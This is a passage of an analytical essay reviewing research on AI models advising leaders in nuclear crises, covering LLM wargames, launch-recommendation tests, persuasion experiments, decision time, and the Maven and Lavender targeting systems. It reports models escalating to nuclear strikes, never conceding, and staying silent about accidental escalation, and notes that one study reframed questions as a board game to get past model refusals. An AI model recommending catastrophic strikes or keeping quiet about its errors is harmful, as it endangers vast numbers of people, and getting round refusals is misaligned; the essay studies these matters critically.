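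Both figures count games, not individual choices, so they do not mean that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", as *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says. By one of Payne's tallies, before the final turn, models chose an action above the threshold for tactical nuclear use 28 times across all games. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 choices, or about one in ten.

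The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models launched all-out nuclear attacks three times. Gemini chose to do so once, on the fourth turn of a game that began with a warning of an imminent enemy strike. The other two attacks came from GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. The simulation sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme to represent an accident, and it turned both choices into all-out attacks.

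No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. If a model gave advice in the same way, a leader who was losing would get many options for fighting on and none for settling.

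### How the rules and briefings shaped the results

Payne calls the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming", but his rules explain part of it. A side that conceded would have lost territory to any opponent that did not, and nothing in the rules rewarded a player for ending a crisis peacefully. The models could not see the scores, but they could see who had gained ground after each turn. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In terms of the deterrence condition, the game made B large and C very small, so it would be surprising if threats had worked well.

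Another rule directly encouraged nuclear use. Threats against cities gained little territory before anyone had used a nuclear weapon and much more afterward.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between games. Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and in these its most escalatory action was, at the median, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and in these the median was between a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and all of its deadline games. Against the other two models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games.

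In one of the deadline games, a contest for mineral rights, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning included the risk that nuclear use could invite retaliation, but also the line "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The model launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. The deadline had lowered S, the value of holding back, because there was no later turn in which to recover. A human player who cared only about winning might have done the same.

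Payne suspects that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm limit, but he had no access to its training and cannot confirm this. He also concedes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. This is a significant problem because two of the deadline briefings gave players reasons to use nuclear weapons as well as a time limit. One told players that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and the other warned of national annihilation and told them to consider all options.

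In one closer comparison in the paper, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate when there was no enforced deadline, even when told in its briefing that a nuclear strike was imminent. But Payne's list of open-ended games does not include that scenario, so it is unclear how many such games there were.

Payne also concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and 27% of 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that". But deterrence requires only that an opponent not escalate further, so these figures count a threat as a failure even if it stopped an opponent from escalating as planned. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Without that comparison, his results cannot show whether the models could be deterred.

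His claim that high credibility on both sides speeds up conflict has even less support. It rests on the game Claude played against itself, which reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 also had high credibility on both sides when it played itself, but that game ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

We can learn more about advice from some of the models' written assessments than from the final scores. With two turns left in one standoff, Claude was close to victory and judged that GPT-5.2's resolve might be "cracking" because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A leader given that assessment would have lowered p just before the opponent escalated.

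Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Payne prompted that side to consider telling its opponent, but no model did. Such a message is one of the easiest assurances to give, and without it the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. The same silence between two governments would raise q, the believed chance of attack.

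### Newer models and the language they reason in

All three of Payne's models are now out of date. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and seven other models, some of them newer. Each model advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed state competing with a non-nuclear rival for a resource. It read a fixed account of nine rounds of rising tension, then recommended one action for the tenth and final round. A nuclear launch would destroy the rival and guarantee victory, and the rival could not retaliate.

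Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed to launch. Alpha could win only by launching when it was far behind, but would win without launching when it was far ahead. Each figure in the table is the share of 30 English-language runs in which the model recommended a launch.

| Model | Alpha far behind | Sides level | Alpha far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
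| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models gave very different advice about the same crisis. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently than in Payne's open-ended games, where it was so restrained that it lost every game against another model. In Touchent's test it recommended a launch even when Alpha was already winning. The decision came in the last round, which fits Payne's finding about deadlines, but the lack of any retaliation could explain it equally well. Either way, good behaviour in one simulation is poor evidence of what a model will recommend in another.

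The language of the question also affected some models' answers. When Touchent asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Japanese instead of English, its launch rate fell from 93% to 17% with the sides level, and from 40% to 0% with Alpha ahead. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate fell from 53% to 13% with Alpha ahead. Other models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese.

The cause seems to be the language the model reasons in. Using the scenario in which Alpha was ahead, Touchent told Sonnet to write out all its analysis in a particular language. When the question was in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs if it wrote its analysis in English and 37% if it wrote it in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned morality and lost lives, although the question did not. Two governments could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis in their own languages and get different advice.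 The instruction itself also mattered, because Sonnet had launched in only 40% of runs before Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English.

These launch rates probably overstate what a leader would see. The prompt left out civilians and ethics, and stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because several models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A leader who asked directly might get a refusal. The test also does not measure deterrence, because with C at zero, only the model's own reluctance could prevent a launch.

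### Earlier wargames and simple corrections

Much of the concern about escalatory advice comes from a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises and partly repeats it. Rivera's team tested five models. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and none calmed the crisis over time. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained using human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

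*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts, divided into 48 teams, played members of the US National Security Council advising the president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Separately, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let an AI weapon choose targets. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the humans, but Lamparth and colleagues found only that they *can* be more aggressive.

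Two other results from this experiment are more worrying for anyone seeking advice. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, even though these included avoiding escalation with China. The researchers also asked the models to write out the discussion within each team, and the result was a "farcical harmony". A leader who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among advisers would have seen very little disagreement. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. All three models are obsolete, and newer ones may do better.

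Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about such results is premature, because simple changes to a model's settings and instructions can reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and started from Rivera's neutral scenario, in which no attack has occurred. They ran the game ten times for each change and scored every action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear escalation.

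One of the changes lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The others each added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
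| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The most effective instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had already been rare. Some escalation remained under every change. By the last day, the average score had reached 11.1 with no changes, 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the request to consider de-escalation.

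The experiment shows that users without technical skill can change a model's tendency to escalate. But if one sentence can make the advice more peaceful, another could presumably make it more warlike, and a leader's staff would write both. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, so it would not restrain a model whose most likely answer is to launch.

Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved anything apart from less escalation. An instruction would make a leader more deterrable, and not just more cautious, only if it made the model's advice depend more closely on the opponent's threats and promises.

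### Whether people adopt the advice

Every test above used models alone or compared them with people who had no AI help. The natural next step is a wargame in which some human teams receive AI advice and others do not. A limited search found no published wargame of this kind. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, August 2025) was still calling for such games, arguing that most beliefs about AI and nuclear crises rest on theory and historical analogy. Rautenbach mentions a structured exercise on AI in nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, but says it was not an experimental wargame.

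Rautenbach argues that wargame players behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do, because they have to compete and face the consequences of their choices in the game. The argument is reasonable, but players who start a nuclear war in a game don't suffer the effects of a real one.

The closest evidence remains Tao Burga's experiment with a simulated nuclear warning. An AI's advice to strike led more people to launch if the AI had always been right before. The experiment had no opponent who could respond, and participants could not question the AI or ask for other options.

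*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated the statement again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

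The debaters moved people an average of 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved them a further 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for one with a professional canvasser.

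The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at telling when a persuader had made things up.

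This matters when an adviser supplies arguments as well as options. A staff officer might offer two reasons to think the neighbour is bluffing, while a model could supply twenty in a few seconds. If some were false, the leader would probably not notice, and p could fall without good reason.

Several differences make a head of government harder to persuade than these participants. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems which side to argue, whereas an AI adviser's instructions usually leave the conclusion open. The participants were online volunteers discussing British policy, and most had far less at stake than a president deciding on war. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller, but still present, among people who already knew more about the issue. A leader who reads a one-page briefing doesn't see the large number of claims that gave the AI its advantage, and rival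 advisers can object before the leader decides.

The AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months later. Such fading would help in a dispute that lasts for years but would do little in a crisis, where the leader may decide the same day.

### From a recommendation to a decision

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a different objection to simulations like Payne's: the situation they depict will not arise. The essay argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or blindly follow one against their own judgement. American law and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping favour human control. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The essay identifies the realistic dangers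 as arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave humans less time to respond. It argues that the focus on nuclear launches by AI distracts from them.

The objection is convincing for machines that launch weapons, and Payne himself writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. It is weaker for advice. A model's list of options can matter even if a leader doesn't follow it blindly, as the missing talks showed. The essay's warning about leaders locking in on the first ideas they hear applies to any list that a model drafts. The essay also calls it most unlikely that a leader would consult an AI when weighing a nuclear strike. Four months later, Donald Trump was reported to have questioned Grok before the raid on Venezuela. That was a conventional operation, and the account rests on one unnamed official, but it makes the idea of a leader consulting a chatbot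 about force harder to dismiss.

A simple formula shows how much simulations of models acting alone can contribute. Let b be the chance that the leader attacks without AI advice, and r the chance that the model recommends an attack. Let f be the chance that such a recommendation changes the mind of a leader who would otherwise have held back. If advice to hold back changes nothing, the chance of an attack is

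b + (1 − b) × r × f

Burga's experiment allows a rough estimate of f. The AI always recommended a strike in the final crisis, so r was 1, and b was 8.8%. Among people whose AI had always been right, the launch rate was 31.4%, so f must have been about 0.25. Among people who had seen it fail once, the launch rate was 9.1%, so f was close to zero. Both estimates depend on a few participants, and none of them was a head of government.

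With b = 0.10 and r = 0.90, an f of 0.25 gives a 30% chance of attack, while an f of 0.02 gives about 12%. Simulations by Payne and Touchent provide evidence about r, which varies from 0 to 1 depending on the model and the prompt, but none about f. A high launch rate is therefore a reason to test a model before giving it to a leader's staff, but it is not an estimate of how likely the leader is to launch.

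The model's effect on deterrence depends on whether r falls when the opponent makes a credible threat. Suppose f = 0.25 and a threat lowers r from 0.90 to 0.20. The chance of attack then drops from 30% to under 15%, so the model's advice makes the threat more effective. If r stays at 0.90 whatever the opponent does, the advice pushes the leader towards war and does not reflect the threat.

A wargame could test this with four groups of teams, with and without AI advice and with and without a credible threat. Suppose that without AI, 60% of teams attack when unthreatened and 20% when threatened, while with AI the figures are 40% and 30%. The threat then reduces the attack rate by 40 percentage points without AI but only 10 with it. Researchers who measured only aggression would miss this difference and call the AI a success, because teams with AI attack slightly less often on average.

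Researchers would need about 75 teams in each group, or 300 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 experts to fill 48 teams, so 300 teams of the same size would require more than 1,300 experts.

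## Whether AI shortens or lengthens the time to decide

A credible threat fails if it arrives too late. Suppose the leader's fleet is due to sail for the disputed island on Friday morning. To prevent the landing, the neighbour has to notice the preparations, agree on a threat and send it. The leader's staff then have to pick out and interpret the message, and the leader has to weigh it and call off the fleet. If the steps after noticing take three days, the neighbour must notice the preparations by Tuesday morning. A later threat might still raise the leader's p from 0.10 to 0.30, above the threshold of 0.20, but the fleet will already have sailed.

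Backing down also takes time. A leader who recalls a fleet needs the neighbouring state to notice before opening fire. Otherwise, that state's promise of restraint gives the leader no reason to back down.

AI could speed up any of these steps. If planning software lets the leader's forces get ready in one day instead of four, the neighbour loses three days in which to make a threat. The neighbour gets some of that time back if its own software detects the preparations sooner.

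*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent and induced shortages of time. A missile in flight creates an inherent shortage, because nobody on the ground can slow it down. People create an induced shortage, for example when commanders expect staff to keep up with a machine's output. Rival governments can also create one for each other if each hurries because it expects the other to.

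### From launch to the president's decision

A ballistic missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to Amoroso and colleagues. After satellites detect the launch, people and computers have to assess the warning and reach the president. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security quotes a *New York Times* description of a president with 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. That leaves less than 15 minutes for everything else, including carrying out the order.

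The first row of the table combines these figures, using a round 30 minutes for the flight. The times for detection, assessment and launch are only illustrative.

| Case | Flight | Detection | Assessment and reaching the president | Carrying out an order | Left to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| AI halves the assessment | 30 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
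| AI halves the assessment, but staff spend 4 minutes checking it | 30 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Missile arrives in 20 minutes | 20 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Missile arrives in 20 minutes and AI halves the assessment | 20 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Faster detection adds very little time to decide, because satellites already detect a launch within seconds. Most of the possible gain is in faster assessment. Even software that detected and assessed the launch instantly would add only seven minutes here, less than the ten minutes lost if the missile arrives ten minutes sooner. An attacker can also shorten the flight without new technology by firing from a submarine close to the coast.

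### Buying back minutes

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the case that AI could give leaders more time. As missiles get faster, AI could "buy back time" for the person who has to respond by recognising a launch sooner. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) and slower, more deliberate thinking (System 2). People in a hurry rely more on System 1. A president with three extra minutes could ask what else might explain the signal, and so might be less likely to strike because of a false alarm.

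Horowitz argues that AI's effect on the time leaders have to decide depends on whether engineers can build effective algorithms for early warning. He also says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, so his argument is about what could happen.

Amoroso and colleagues call the hope of gaining time an illusion, because staff would have to use the saved minutes to check the machine. Staff cannot tell from a high average accuracy whether a particular alarm is right. Image-recognition systems also make mistakes that a human would easily avoid, and they are often too opaque for anyone to see quickly why they raised an alarm. The third row of the table shows the result if checking takes longer than the time saved.

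The objection is only partly convincing. Staff already check alarms from existing systems, so only the checking that AI adds counts against it. Some of that could also happen while the president is talking to advisers. Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements of how long the added checking would take.

The best evidence may also arrive late, and this limit is harder to overcome. In 1983 Petrov had to wait some minutes before ground radar could have detected any missiles, because they would first have had to rise above the horizon. Better software would not have shortened that wait. AI might get a president on the telephone earlier, but for the first extra minutes the president would have only satellite data.

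The system also saves the most time when nobody checks it. Horowitz expects new technology to go through a period of hype, when people think it works better than it does, and perhaps later a "trust gap", when it works better than they think. During the hype, staff might skip the checks and give the president 18 minutes to consider a false alarm that looks certain. In a trust gap, they might spend so long checking a reliable system that it saves no time. The president gets useful extra minutes only if the checks are short and the system is reliable enough to justify short checks.

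### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

*Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) archives transcripts from a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the American president. Early-warning systems report incoming nuclear missiles, and the participant has 15 minutes to respond. The retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works.

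Weiner and Kütt ran their sessions between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, then interviewed them. The research consisted of an experiment and two controlled observations, according to CISAC's announcement of a talk by Weiner, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024). She concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making.

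That conclusion matters for deterrence, which relies on leaders being able to weigh the consequences of their choices. Because the participants included policy professionals, it is also more relevant to governments than a study of students alone would be. But the president in this scenario faces shock, unfamiliar options and conflicting advice as well as a deadline, so the study does not isolate the deadline's effect. Burga's simulated warnings and Payne's games do not isolate it either. Researchers would have to compare people who had 15 minutes with people who had an hour. Leaders who depart from rational choice also do not necessarily launch more often.

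What people choose in a hurry could depend partly on which options they are shown. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment by Weiner in which more people chose not to launch when the list of options included not launching. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that these people had wanted a fourth option but lacked the presence of mind to ask for it.

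Adding a worse option can make people more willing to choose a nuclear strike. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon to save American troops in a war with Iran. Some people who refused to use a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians when the only alternative was no strike chose it when the researchers added a bomb that would kill two million. The smaller bomb looked better next to the larger one, which psychologists call the decoy effect.

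These surveys polled the public, so they are weak evidence of how often a president would launch. They suggest, though, that extra time may not help a president who spends it choosing from a bad list of options. An AI system could draft five strike options in a few seconds and save the staff ten minutes, but someone would still have to use that time to ask why the options don't include waiting.

### Forces that can wait

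The 15-minute deadline depends partly on how long a missile takes to arrive and partly on launch on warning, the policy of launching land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. A president confident that the country's submarines will survive could let the deadline pass and respond only after confirming that an attack had happened. Waiting might mean losing the land-based missiles, but it would avoid starting a nuclear war because of a software fault.

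Horowitz's main prediction is that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. A state that fears losing those forces has more reason to speed everything up.

AI could also weaken that confidence. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might track the trucks that carry mobile missiles. If a truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an incoming missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of its last known position, an area of roughly 870 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. If the missile takes ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Continuous tracking with updates to the missile in flight would shrink it further. Horowitz doubts that an attacker could rely on this, because the attacker would have to find,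 follow and hit all the trucks at nearly the same time while the other side tried to hide them.

Fast conventional warfare puts similar pressure on leaders. Horowitz explains that a government might fear losing so quickly that it would have no time for a reasoned nuclear decision. It could respond by adopting launch on warning or by pre-delegation, authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Pre-delegation particularly weakens deterrence of the leader, because an opponent's last-minute threat cannot change a decision the leader has already handed to commanders. Horowitz counters that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and short deadlines, but he concedes that an attack on command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces could still put nuclear weapons at risk.

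Automation can also reduce the need to hurry. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send out the order by rocket. A leader who trusted such a system would have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, because retaliation could follow even if the leadership were dead. But the system might wrongly treat silence from the General Staff as a sign that the leadership had been killed. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

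### Maven and the war with Iran

Commanders using the Maven Smart System are choosing to go faster when no incoming missile forces them to. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors and highlights possible targets for analysts to review. It then sends strike requests up the chain of command and stores the damage assessments afterwards. Without Maven, staff do much of this by hand. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

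Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of a time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war that began in 2003, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Her account is the source of this often-repeated comparison.

Her evidence came from exercises and from interviews, which she quoted without naming the speakers in order to protect them. She does not say how the corps measured performance. The two numbers may also count different groups, because one covers the people in the cell and the other may include support staff. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and their employees are presumably not counted among the 20. The comparison supports the claim that Maven saves a lot of labour, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

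Probasco's comparison also measures staff, not time. Kahn and colleagues cite her for the claim that Maven made accurate targeting 100 times faster. That figure matches the ratio of 2,000 staff to 20, but her comparison does not show such a saving in time. An officer told C4ISRNET that a target pass at the corps now takes less than a minute, but that is one part of the process, and the report concerns exercises, not a decision to go to war.

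Army leaders hope Maven will help them make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used Maven extensively, according to press reporting that Kahn and colleagues cite. Senior commanders reportedly received information for decisions within minutes instead of hours or days. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, mentions reports that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but planners could have chosen many of the targets before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone considered each one. The Pentagon has since decided to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in military planning and budgets.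 CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) dates the news to April.

Such speed matters for deterrence during a war because the threat of further strikes gives an enemy a reason to stop only while it still has something to lose and time to agree on a response. If a fast campaign destroys the enemy's communications on the first day, its leaders may be unable to offer terms the next day. We don't know whether this happened in Iran.

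### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

Targeting software can also suggest targets faster than people can properly review them. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. Amoroso and colleagues rely on investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. One anonymous source said that personnel often acted only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds making sure that a target was male before authorising a bombing.

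The same investigations reported that Lavender had an error rate of about 10%, and that the people it wrongly marked included some with little or no connection to a militant group. Checking that a target is male would not catch a man wrongly linked to such a group. Another account in the investigations described superiors judging staff by how many targets they produced.

Kahn and colleagues write that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They give no other figure for how long officers took.

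The source may have described his own habit accurately even if other officers took longer. His anonymous account alone cannot establish the normal time, though the footnote describing it as unlikely doesn't disprove it. Amoroso and colleagues go too far in treating the reported practice as enough to show breaches of the law of armed conflict. The two accounts are closer on responsibility, because people set the standard in both. Commanders rewarded speed and volume in one and decided how much uncertainty to accept in the other.

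Amoroso and colleagues also suggest that hurried staff might accept a machine's recommendations because of what Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the tendency to judge from the information in view and ignore what is missing. Staff can see a name on a target list, but they need time to find evidence that the person is a civilian. The same could happen to a leader who sees a 5% forecast on the screen but has not opened a message containing an ambassador's doubts. This explanation draws on general psychology, not tests of the officers involved.

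### Who gets the saved minutes

When a missile is on its way, the deadline is fixed, so each minute analysts save can give the president another minute to decide. Most military decisions have no fixed deadline. Suppose it used to take four hours to find a target and one hour to consider it. If software finds the target in five minutes, the commander could consider it for three hours and still finish earlier than before, or approve it in five minutes and strike almost five hours sooner.

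Military incentives favour using AI to act faster. Horowitz quotes Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defence who set up the team behind Project Maven, on operating at "machine speed". The aim is to act again before the opponent has responded to the last move, which leaves the opponent less time to think.

In a simple example, two rival governments can each take a day over a crisis decision or rush it in an hour. A government gains 3 points for being faster than its rival, loses 3 for being slower, and loses 2 if it rushes, because rushing leads to mistakes. The table shows one government's total points.

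| | Rival takes a day | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes a day | 0 | −3 |
| Rushes | +1 | −2 |

Each government does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by taking a day. If the faster side gained only 1 and the slower side lost only 1, each would do better by taking the day. Governments race when the advantage of speed is greater than the expected harm from mistakes. Survivable forces reduce that advantage, which is another reason to take Horowitz's emphasis on second-strike capability seriously. Hype about AI makes mistakes look less likely and so makes rushing more attractive.

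Horowitz also notes that states respond more to how fast they believe other states are than to how fast they actually are. A rival that believes Maven made American targeting 100 times faster may spend less time on its own decisions, even though the figure came from a headcount.

### The thirteen days of 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He and most of his advisers leaned at first towards an air strike, and he would probably have ordered one if he had been forced to choose that afternoon. But he could wait, because the missiles were not all ready to fire and Moscow did not know that he had found them. After six days of argument he announced a naval blockade instead.

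The blockade gave the two leaders time to exchange threats and assurances. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, after Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Those promises raised S, the value to Khrushchev of backing down, and the two leaders could not have worked them out in 15 minutes.

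A longer crisis also left more time for an accident or a local commander to start a war. On 27 October Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without approval from Moscow, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate at once.

AI could have lengthened or shortened the Cuban missile crisis. Software that recognised the missile sites earlier would have given Kennedy more days to decide before the sites were ready. A targeting system that produced a complete strike plan on the first morning would not have changed the deadline, but it would have made it easier to strike before anyone had worked out the blockade. Faster translation and secure communication would have helped both leaders, because Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which first offered a way out, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full.

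## Fear, responsibility and the people around the leader

The deterrence condition treats C, the loss a leader expects if the opponent fights, as a number, but a leader also has to feel that loss to be deterred by it. A prime minister who reads that a war would kill 40,000 soldiers might lie awake over it or carry on with the meeting. If seeing the loss as a tidy page of figures made it feel half as bad, the leader in the first example would invade the disputed island instead of holding back, even if every figure was correct.

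In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He could already ask for casualty estimates, so the film probably affected him emotionally more than it informed him. In the same entry he resolved to keep a strong deterrent as well as to prevent a nuclear war, so dread did not turn him against the weapons. The entry is at least evidence about a head of government, though it cannot show what he would have done in a crisis.

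### Numbing to large losses

People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could make this weakness more dangerous even if humans nominally remain in charge. Their main evidence is the survey about a war with Iran that also showed the decoy effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports the survey in full.

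The survey described a ground war that the United States could win, and a nuclear strike on a major city that would end it sooner with no more American deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among respondents told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw the two strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. That leaves about 35% who chose the smaller strike, only slightly more than had supported it alone.

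Slovic and Lin take the similar support for the two strikes as a sign of numbing. But some people may have followed a rule regardless of the death toll, such as never using nuclear weapons or always putting American troops first. The fall to 5.1% shows that most people could tell the two numbers apart once they had something to compare them with.

If leaders are numb to their own side's losses in the same way, larger threats add little deterrence. If the neighbour threatened losses twenty times as great as before and the leader's dread grew in proportion, C would rise from 40 to 800, and the threshold of credibility needed to deter would be just over 0.01. If dread grew by only a quarter, C would be 50 and the threshold would be 0.17. A leader who put p at 0.10 would hold back in the first case and attack in the second.

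The survey cannot confirm this, because the civilians killed in its scenario were Iranian, while deterrence depends on what a leader fears losing. But respondents who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as projected American troop deaths rose. Continuing the ground war would have caused those deaths, so they lowered S, the value of holding back. An opponent that threatens to kill more soldiers in a war already under way might therefore provoke the escalation it wants to prevent.

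None of these respondents used AI, so the survey is evidence only about the human weakness. The pattern appeared even though they had explicit casualty figures, which supports Slovic and Lin's point that more accurate information would not cure it. The rest of their argument is conjecture. They expect warnings, images and reports to arrive faster than officials can digest them, and officials to focus on whatever is easiest to picture, such as saving troops, while famine and a ruined climate remain abstract. In one of their hypothetical cases, software correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and q rises because a worried official takes this as a possible preparation for attack.

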